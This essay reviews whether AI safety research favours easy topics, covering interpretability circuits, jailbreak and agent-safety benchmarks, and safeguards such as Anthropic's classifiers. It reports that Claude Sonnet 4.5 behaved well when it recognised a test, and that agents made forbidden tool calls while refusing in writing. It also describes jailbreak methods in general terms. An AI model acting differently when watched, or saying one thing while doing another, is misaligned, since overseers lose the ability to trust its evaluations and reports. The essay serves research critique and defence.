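Several crowded topics rank low and several nearly empty ones rank high, as critics of the field would predict. Interpretability is a mixed case. Much the same small group of people ranked checking and using interpretability methods 13th and analysis of features and circuits 60th, so a simple bias towards their own field cannot explain the difference. They also disagreed more about features and circuits than about any other topic but one.

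Many of these rankings rest on very few raters. Only four people rated tests for deception and scheming, and if a fifth had answered "disagree" to both statements, the topic would have fallen from third to twentieth. The ranking of research on uncovering abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured is firmer evidence for the same preference. Sixteen people rated this topic, more than any other, and it came sixth with very little disagreement. The result for model organisms, which had 14 raters, is also fairly robust.

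The survey gives less support to critics who want more agent foundations research. Decision theory ranked 53rd and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, ranked 59th, with ten or eleven raters each. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a two-year horizon handicaps long-term research. The horizon cannot explain why embedded agency also scored only 3.55 for importance, but the harm threshold of 100 deaths might. A serious industrial accident could kill that many people, and someone who mainly fears human extinction would want to ask about extinction instead. The survey also cannot address Silva and Oduro's own concern, because every topic under fairness and ethics had too few ratings to rank.

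Eliciting latent knowledge, a well-known hard problem that Wentworth's Alice gave up on, fits the streetlight account closely. Respondents rated it 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. They thought it mattered but doubted that $10 million would produce much progress.

The streetlight effect explains the neglect of control and tests for scheming less well. If researchers avoid these topics because they are hard, experts should have rated them less tractable than jailbreak defence or circuit analysis, but experts rated them more tractable. Researchers may have already made the easiest gains in the crowded topics, so that another $10 million would achieve less there. The ratings may also reflect what is tractable for a funder rather than for a student, who may have no access to a suitable model and needs a paper within the year. Or the experts may have been too hopeful about young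 topics. O'Brien and colleagues trace control research to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and cite a 2024 paper for its early form, so when they ran their survey few people had worked on it long enough to get stuck.

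## Has interpretability studied small models and hand-picked circuits because they are easy?

Interpretability is the largest topic in published safety research, with 761 papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Critics say much of this work explains small models doing well-defined tasks because those are what researchers know how to explain. The field's best-known circuit is a good place to start, because its discoverers said why they chose the task.

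### Mary, John and GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, and a simple rule solves it: find the names in the sentence, drop any that occur twice, and give the one left.

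GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head carries information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do most of the task. When the model reaches the second "John", several heads register that the name has appeared before, and where. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to steer the attention of the last group, the name movers, away from both Johns. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

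The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced one head's output with what it would have produced if the sentence had contained three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. Once they knew which heads affected the answer directly, they looked for the heads that affected those.

By one measure the explanation was good. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. On average, GPT-2 small scores the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one. With every head outside the circuit disabled, the gap was within 0.46 points of that, so Wang and colleagues credited the circuit with 87 per cent of the model's performance.

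The circuit did less well on harder tests. When the researchers disabled the name movers, other heads took over, and the preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent. They added these backup heads to the circuit, then checked for other missing parts by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model. The two differed little when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which they differed by up to 3.09 points, nearly the whole of the original preference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had come closer to the whole model on the first measure, with a gap of only 0.1. It was easier to show that this circuit was incomplete, so relying on the convenient first measure alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

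Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is "linguistically meaningful and admits an interpretable algorithm". In other words, they picked a task whose solution a person could write down, then looked for that solution inside the model. They gave no particular reason for using GPT-2 small, but OpenAI had published its weights, it could do the task, and it was small enough to search head by head.

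This was an ambitious project in 2022. Most earlier work had explained simple behaviours in small models or roughly described complicated ones in larger models, and Wang and colleagues believed theirs was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. That makes it easy to defend as a first look, but researchers have kept returning to it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task in the same model, partly because the right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), "so success is easy to score", and partly to allow comparison with earlier findings. Each paper on the circuit makes the next one easier to write, much as well-studied genes attract more study.

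*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a transcript in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and Berkeley. The circuit is now so familiar that asking an AI agent to rediscover it may test the agent's memory.

### A model 600 times larger

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for GPT-2 small. They all worked at Google DeepMind, which built Chinchilla, so they had access to the model that outsiders lack. They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it goes from identifying the right answer to producing the matching letter.

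The methods carried over to this model. Using three standard techniques, the team found 45 components that accounted for 80 per cent of the direct push towards the right letter: 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 blocks of neurons. When the team copied the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. Some of the heads attend directly to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

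It was much harder to work out what information these heads were using. The team guessed that they represent something like "the third item in a list", and the guess held up when they changed the punctuation or removed the introduction to the question. When they replaced the labels A to D with random capital letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did badly at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The team also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effect mattered much less once they counted indirect effects. They had explained only the last steps of the circuit, and they described the work as labour-intensive and their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory".

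They also used the six subjects on which Chinchilla did particularly well, assuming this would make the circuit easier to find, and left for later the question of how the model knows the right answer. They said this openly, but it was still a favourable case for testing whether circuit analysis works on large models.

Nobody could have found this circuit in a much smaller model. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so 26 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Lieberum and colleagues thought this was probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is hard to learn. A small model trained on more of these questions might therefore have developed a similar ability, though perhaps through a different mechanism.

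### Small models, clean answers and good-looking examples

Critics object to the choice of models, of tasks and of examples, and the evidence differs for each.

Researchers have clearly favoured small models. Lieberum and colleagues named this focus as one of the two main weaknesses of earlier circuit analysis, and Wang and colleagues listed the size of GPT-2 small among the limitations of their work. Students who lack access to the internals of the best models have good reason to study small ones, but this doesn't show that the field needs another study of GPT-2 small.

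Tasks with clean answers also shape what researchers learn, though less obviously. Both teams measured how strongly the model preferred the right option to the wrong ones. Neither explained how the model came to consider those options, although GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent, leaving about half for other words. Wang and colleagues also set aside the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, though the model cannot do the task if all of those after the first layer are disabled. A task with a one-word answer is also very different from most of what worries people about advanced AI, such as a model that misleads its users over a long conversation.

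The complaint about examples is the most serious, because even an honest researcher can be fooled. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. They used a common method, which is to feed the model many sentences, find the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and see what they have in common. For neuron 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

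Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random and 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. Two people judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron or direction or had been drawn at random.

| What the judges saw | Both judges found a pattern |
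|---|---|
| Top ten sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten sentences drawn at random | 14% |

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested BERT neurons on four datasets. The same neuron seemed to have different meanings in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They attributed this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers only a narrow range of English. They did find evidence that some directions have a stable meaning, and they recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. A researcher who uses only one can find a meaning for almost any neuron, including neurons that have none.

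Researchers disagree about how widespread such illusions are. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that some methods of replacing part of a model's internal activity could also make a wrong explanation look right. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion was too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations could count as illusions. They thought the illusions seen in practice came from how that team trained and evaluated its method. If researchers can't agree on when an explanation is wrong, they will also have trouble telling which of their easy successes are real.

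### Where newcomers go

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that too many junior researchers were going into interpretability. At the end of the June 2023 session of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie, who taught interpretability, said he had steered too many people towards it himself. He described his own early reasoning as wanting to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, then choosing interpretability "without asking too many questions".

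This is Wentworth's selection story, but interpretability attracts newcomers both because it offers quick results and because, as Segerie admits, it is a highly engaging introduction to AI research. His figures show what beginners found appealing in one year, and the ARENA projects may partly reflect what the programme taught. They are weak evidence of where experienced people worked, and Segerie was less confident that interpretability was overcrowded among them.

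He also argued that the work was unlikely to be useful. Detecting deception was the main reason people gave for doing interpretability, and he could not see how explaining the Mary and John example would help with it. He thought researchers had studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, because they were easy to study. He predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone.

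The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment on Segerie's post. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. If he is right, the lack of a convincing route from a small circuit to a safer AI system is only a weak objection. But curious researchers in any field could make the same argument, so it cannot show that interpretability deserves more people than some other basic research.

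### Moving to models in use

Interpretability researchers have moved on to larger models. In March 2025, Anthropic published studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, that used a method called circuit tracing. The method builds a simplified copy of the model and draws a graph of the steps that lead to a particular answer. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first arriving at Texas and then at Austin. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they described were among these successes.

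So readers of these studies mostly see examples that worked, as with earlier circuits. But Anthropic's team also reported a success rate of a quarter. The team chose the prompts, so that rate is not an estimate for everything people ask the model. Still, critics can check it, and later researchers can try to improve on it.

Some critics also worked with the people they criticised. Stephen Casper, who made the complaints about toy examples and cherry-picking that Segerie repeated, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field's unsolved problems. Other co-authors included Arthur Conmy, one of the discoverers of the GPT-2 circuit, and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and had worked on the Chinchilla study.

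### DeepMind changes course

By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had given up hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. He now hoped to identify most of a model's concepts most of the time and fill the gaps with other techniques. In December 2025, his team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems by how much solving them might help advanced AI go well, an approach it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own, and said most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, such as those of agents that reason at length in complicated settings.

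The team's main regret concerned sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 on. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list, in the hope that each item will have one meaning a person can understand. The team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity with a given number of items, and found designs that improved this score. Perfect accuracy would have been wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and the team did not know how much error was acceptable or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

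The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on their output would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. They did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal, or that a model represents whether it knows anything about a person or place. The team concluded that the autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough "to justify the field's levels of investment".

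This is the closest that a leading group in the field has come to admitting a streetlight effect. It meets the definition because it is a claim about how much effort the next piece of work deserves, and the group had reason to wish it were false. They blame a convenient score more than a convenient model, since the method ran without trouble on the largest systems. Segerie, meanwhile, had become more hopeful about interpretability since 2023, and sparse autoencoders were among his main reasons.

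The team recommends replacing the old score with proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that give clear feedback and stand in for goals that nobody can yet test directly. Its example comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to build a steering vector, a pattern that they can add to or subtract from a model's internal activity. When they subtracted the pattern for noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

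Sparse autoencoders did no better on this task than the simple vector, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this result to argue for trying simple methods first. The case also counts against Segerie's prediction, since changing the model's internals revealed something that behavioural tests had missed. He might not accept it as a counterexample, because in 2023 he doubted whether steering vectors count as interpretability. The 8 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because subtracting a pattern may have side effects. The DeepMind team says a core difficulty is verifying that a behaviour depends on the model noticing a test.

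### Does measuring usefulness correct the bias?

Proxy tasks correct one kind of streetlight effect. A team that has to do something useful with its explanations will soon notice if a score no longer reflects reality, as the DeepMind team did. That team also has a sensible rule for choosing proxies, which is to reject any proxy if success on it would not make you believe you were closer to the real goal.

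But a proxy task must be something that today's models do and researchers can measure, so the method favours problems that researchers can already study to some extent. The team acknowledges that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would ace a test but miss strategic deception. Where the best available proxies are extremely limited, the team advises researchers to wait until models are capable enough to provide better ones.

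Waiting makes sense if a problem will soon become easier to study without the researchers' own work. This has already happened with evaluation awareness, the tendency of a model to notice that it is being tested. Researchers could hardly study it while models seldom noticed, but more capable models have made it easier to study. The advice to wait fits less well with the team's other priorities. Because the team takes short timelines seriously, it wants its work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values work that is useful in two to five. If good proxies for the worst failures arrive shortly before the failures do, researchers who waited will have little time left to use them.

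*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes a different objection. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, but under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with less demanding methods that treat the model as a closed box. The post predicts that the surviving projects will be those that can compete, whether or not they produce any understanding. It argues that even methods that turn a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences would neither compete nor produce understanding, because nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a sentence and the sentence may be invented. It calls for researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

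Ngo had defended interpretability against Segerie's demand for a route to impact, and he was troubled to see a leading team adopt a similar one. In the comments on the DeepMind post, he argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, another of the Chinchilla researchers, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work, so people who think such work can succeed should generally prefer it. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

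Both sides have a point. Shah values the chance that the next piece of work reduces risk, while Ngo values what an unexpected discovery would reveal about where else to look, which no proxy task measures. We can't tell from history how many interpretability researchers should follow Ngo, because people remember Newton and forget the curious scientists whose questions went nowhere. The DeepMind team leaves some room for curiosity by suggesting that researchers explore freely for a limited period, about two weeks in its own case, and then look for a proxy task to test their idea. Two weeks may be enough to find a surprising behaviour in a model, but it is very little time to develop a new theory of how networks compute.

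*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a safety agenda, left out interpretability, and one of its authors wrote under the post that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had a simpler explanation for the field's long attachment to reverse engineering, which he blamed on the community's "genius worship culture". If he is right, part of the excess attention to reverse engineering came from prestige rather than a streetlight effect, though the result looks the same. The remedy would also differ, because better proxy tasks would not stop people from following a famous researcher into the next approach.

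### Fruit flies and transformers

Wang and colleagues defended their narrow focus by comparing it to the study of model organisms in biology. Research on fruit flies, for example, has produced findings that hold far beyond one species, and they thought detailed accounts of one task in one model could yield similarly general findings in machine learning.

The comparison with flies is reasonable up to a point. Flies are useful to medicine because they share ancestors, and therefore many genes, with people. GPT-2 small and the largest language models have no common ancestor in that sense, but both are transformers and learn by predicting text, so there is some reason to expect them to solve similar problems in similar ways. The experimental evidence on how often they do is mixed so far.

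Of the work on small models, the techniques have transferred best to larger ones. Researchers used the methods from GPT-2 small to find components in Chinchilla, and they scaled sparse autoencoders up to the most capable models without the method failing. But researchers can run a technique on a large model without learning much from it, which is what disappointed the DeepMind team.

Some discoveries in small models have transferred too. Researchers first described induction heads in tiny two-layer models, and Wang and colleagues then found them in GPT-2 small, though in an unexpected role. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were an early sign of a wider problem. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that similar behaviour was distorting some of their results, and the DeepMind team lists self-repair, in which a network compensates for a disabled part, among the main obstacles to reverse engineering.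 Although this problem counts against the method, it was useful to discover it with little compute.

Other expectations did not hold. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that mattered most did not attend to the two names, which suggested a more complicated process. Lieberum and colleagues say one might have expected Chinchilla to find the right letter by a mechanism like that of induction heads, attending to the text of the correct answer and reading off a label stored there. Its heads attended to the labels instead. They call it an open question whether different models use the same algorithms.

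A better test of the fruit-fly defence would start with a list of mechanisms from small models, chosen before anyone knows which ones also appear in larger models. For each mechanism, researchers would predict what a much larger model does, check the prediction, and publish the result whether or not the prediction was right. They could also compare how long it takes to explain a large model's behaviour with and without a small model's circuit as a starting point. If the small circuit saved little time, the case for studying more of them would be weak, even if a few of the mechanisms also appeared in the large model.

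Such tests would not help with behaviours that small models don't have. Similarly, human genes with no counterpart in mice tend to go unstudied. The behaviours most likely to be missing from small language models include some that most worry safety researchers, such as noticing a test and behaving differently because of it. Researchers can sometimes train a flaw of this kind into an open model on purpose, but they could not have learned from studying GPT-2 small that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would develop it without deliberate training.

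## Do single-message chatbot jailbreaks get more attention than they deserve?

Red-teaming is the second-largest topic in published safety research, with 422 papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Its simplest case is a jailbreak that takes a single message to a chatbot. Critics inside the field think researchers write too many papers about these jailbreaks. Whether they are right depends on whether chatbot misuse matters, how much one more paper would add, and whether a single exchange shows how a model will behave in a long conversation or when it can take actions. Image recognition researchers had a similar argument several years earlier.

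### Tiny changes to pictures

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier give a picture a different label. Other researchers turned this finding into a standard problem. An attacker receives a randomly chosen picture *x* and looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error, where the size of the change, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε. A common limit lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The classifier's robustness is the share of pictures it still labels correctly after these changes.

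In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences that assumed an attacker could only make invisible changes to an input, and that usually cited security as their motivation. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only in this way, and found none. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they don't need to stay close to an original.

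The pixel problem had clear rules and a numerical score, which made follow-up papers easy to write. One of the critics, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to propose the size limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions essentially optimised the score itself. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest known defence for pictures of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks under the standard rules. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the picture fooled it after a median of six tries.

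The score was unreliable even when researchers followed the test's rules. Finding the worst possible change is computationally hard, so a researcher who searches badly will report that a defence is stronger than it is. Later work showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

This comes close to a pure streetlight effect, at least for the papers that claimed to improve security. Goodfellow added a note to the critique saying that research on tiny changes can still be useful basic science. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly argues that robustness measures progress that accuracy misses, because a classifier that beats people on ordinary pictures may do no better than guessing on altered ones. These are good reasons to study tiny changes, but they don't justify claiming that the results protect anyone.

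### Why one message is convenient

Real people try to jailbreak chatbots and can type whatever they like, so jailbreak research avoids the main fault that Gilmer and colleagues found. But it is also easy to do. A researcher can take a public list of harmful requests, such as the one in HarmBench, send each request to a model in a single message, and have another language model judge the replies. Open-weight models are free to download, and companies sell access to their own models by the query.

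Settings other than single-message chat take more work to study. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that take several messages, notes that most of a single-message attack is in the message itself, while success in a conversation also depends on how attackers use each reply and when they change direction or stop. To test an agent, researchers have to build a mock workplace with tools and records. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a study of AI agents, cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks which found that the overwhelming majority test what models write, and which identified none that scored written refusals and actions together.

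The automatic judge is the weakest part of the convenient method. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. It points out that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. A judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence it is judging. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. A defence that screens answers with a similar model will block the same 80. The defence then appears perfect, although 20 harmful answers still get through.

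The pixel problem had an exact definition of success, and researchers could search for the worst case automatically. Jailbreak researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer. People still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so a low attack success rate may only mean that no skilled attacker has tried. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to reproduce. Studying single-message jailbreaks is easy in that it yields a result by the deadline, but it is much less clear that these results add up to progress.

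Rando and colleagues think a paper in this area should either expose a real weakness whose potential harm is clear and immediate or advance scientific understanding, preferably by studying a narrow problem with exact rules. They give the pixel problem, which remains unsolved after a decade, as an example of the second kind. Despite their differences, they and Gilmer's team both want authors to say which purpose a paper serves and to accept being judged on that basis.

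### Does a refusal carry over?

Single-message tests would be an efficient way to study jailbreaks if their results held in other settings. *MultiBreak* (2026), another benchmark of longer attacks, reports that conversations expose failures that single messages miss, and that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. The comparison may overstate the advantage of conversations, because the researchers grouped requests by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so they were apparently using requests on which a conversation had already worked.

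An attacker with more turns also has more chances to succeed. If each message had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, six messages would succeed 47 per cent of the time. *MT-JailBench* warns that one method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a chatbot, since real users can send as many messages as they like. But if extra attempts explain the whole gap between single-message and multi-turn success rates, researchers could predict the multi-turn score by applying a simple correction to the single-message score.

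The evidence on agents is more detailed. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mock tools for work in fields such as finance and education, then made requests that the rules of the job forbade. All six sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the models were instructed to check that each action was authorised. If those cases came from all the forbidden requests made under that instruction, the rate was about 5 per cent.

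Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. In most of the six fields, the researchers counted any use of a tool that opened sensitive data as forbidden, and they judged only the model's final message. A model that opened a student's record and then declined to reveal its contents would therefore count as a failure, though a milder one than sending the record to a stranger.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests, each in a version for plain chat and in versions for a model with tools. Its main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the same share for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

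| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they had refused in chat, but chat refusal rates are a poor guide to which model is safer. Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to act on the ones it had refused. Across the five models, the rank correlation between how often a model refused in chat and how rarely it made unsafe calls was −0.1, which is close to zero, although a comparison of only five models could easily miss a real relationship.

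A low rate of unsafe calls can also be misleading. Command R7B called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It looks safer than Qwen partly because it seldom calls tools. Gupta and colleagues also changed the wording of a request when they added tools, which may explain some of the gap. They recorded the models' calls without carrying them out, and none of the five models is among the most capable of 2026.

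Most of the gap appeared without any jailbreak. When Gupta and colleagues added jailbreak-style pressure, unsafe calls on previously refused requests rose in Qwen and Mistral, but stayed the same or fell slightly in the other three models. Looking for cleverer messages would be unlikely to reveal this failure, because an ordinary harmful request is enough to cause it. Telling the models to be careful helped all five and cut Gemma's rate from 25 to 3 per cent, but Qwen's was still 39 per cent.

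Two other studies help explain why refusals transfer badly. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools still detect harmful requests but apply a different threshold for refusing them. Much of the change occurs as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. This fits an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who measured an internal signal associated with refusal. The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and a weak signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13 to 34 per cent of the unsafe calls in four models, but 90 per cent in Gemma. When this prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all rather than a safer one.

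Training on written refusals can also lead models to refuse harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot in which this happened in three combinations of model and training method, while the models still made at least 95 per cent of the harmless calls they should have made. After the same training, two other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests, and another produced repetitive nonsense. The pilot used one training run per combination, so the successes need repeating, but they are evidence against dismissing all work on chat refusals as irrelevant to agents.

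### Misuse and safeguards

Defenders of jailbreak research can reply that people do try to misuse chatbots, and that jailbreaks give unusually clear evidence of failure. A single jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, even if the model has refused every earlier attempt. Some researchers also think jailbreaks are easier to defend against than altered pictures, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. Rando and colleagues doubt this, since the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways.

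The work has also contributed to safeguards that companies use. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written set of rules. In automated tests described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one.

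That protection raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the forbidden requests in a subject.

Anthropic learned from further attacks what to change. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first system judged messages and replies separately, and testers learned to exploit this. The researchers replaced it with a classifier that reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and two in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate. That difference alone is weak evidence, because if the two designs were equally vulnerable,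 testers would still find two or fewer weaknesses in the second about a quarter of the time.

The final version rests on more testing. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the systems under development, and nobody got the final one to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. It refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the first version, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed. This figure is low partly because the system uses a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, an idea borrowed from interpretability. All these figures come from Anthropic, which built the system, and they concern a narrow range of weapons.

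Independent testers see progress too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, and experts took 40 times as long to jailbreak the second for biological misuse. Xander Davies, who tests such safeguards, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that these gains come mainly from effort and investment rather than from more capable models. He has seen much less progress where attackers can alter a model's weights.

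Rando and colleagues caution that making most attacks fail is different from making the worst one fail, and think researchers have made barely any progress on the worst case. Making attacks slower still helps somewhat against misuse, since each added hour should deter some people who lack skill or patience, but it helps less against a determined group that needs to succeed only once.

### Another jailbreak paper

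Javier Rando, now at Anthropic, argued in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) that academics had turned jailbreaks into a competition for slightly higher success rates. He thought the first papers were important because they showed that anyone could talk a model out of its refusals, and later that attackers could automate this. In his view, most of the papers that followed found better ways to exploit weaknesses that were already known.

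Rando compares this with research on buffer overflows, programming errors that let attackers write into parts of a computer's memory they shouldn't reach. He says that after an early paper explained how to exploit them, the influential work found fundamentally different exploits or built defences, and researchers did not write hundreds of papers on variations. He wants jailbreak researchers to attack systems whose developers claim they are robust, look for new kinds of weakness, and study new kinds of system, such as agents.

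His best evidence is that researchers still test defences with one of the original automated attacks and ignore its slightly better successors. An attack that raises the success rate from 80 to 85 per cent on a model already known to be vulnerable is unlikely to change any developer's decision. Habit may explain part of this, since an old attack makes new results easy to compare with earlier ones, as the GPT-2 circuit does in interpretability.

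The Anthropic case supports Rando's distinction. Testers working with the company found the attacks that improved the classifiers, and these attacks exposed new weaknesses in a system its makers believed to be strong. Nobody has measured how much the hundreds of published papers contributed to the system, so the case is better evidence for red-teaming in general than for another conference paper. In the survey described earlier, the few experts who rated defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks placed them 51st of 76 topics, which suggests that they expected modest returns from more money.

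Some of Rando's colleagues objected that researchers are bad at judging the value of their own work, so his advice may deter the wrong people. He agrees that reviewers should share the job of judging it. Others told him that incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would prefer newcomers to work on more promising problems whenever they can.

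Tests of agents would give newcomers much the same training, and they are easier to score than they used to seem. A judge has to decide whether a paragraph is harmful, but a short program can check whether a model called a forbidden tool. Cartagena and Teixeira's team and Gupta's team both used such programs. Building a realistic workplace for the agent still takes the most work, but a student can now start from the ones these teams designed.

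## Do safety evaluations test what is easy to test?

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out with a tool, so a test that checks only what the model says can miss a dangerous action. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's talk *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments* made a broader version of this criticism about tests of how AI systems tend to behave. He developed the argument in a paper with Edward James Young, an engineering researcher at Cambridge.

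### The questionnaire argument

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) object to questionnaires that describe an imagined situation to a model and usually offer it a fixed set of answers. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Testers add up the answers and often present the total as a measure of something as broad as safety or trustworthiness.

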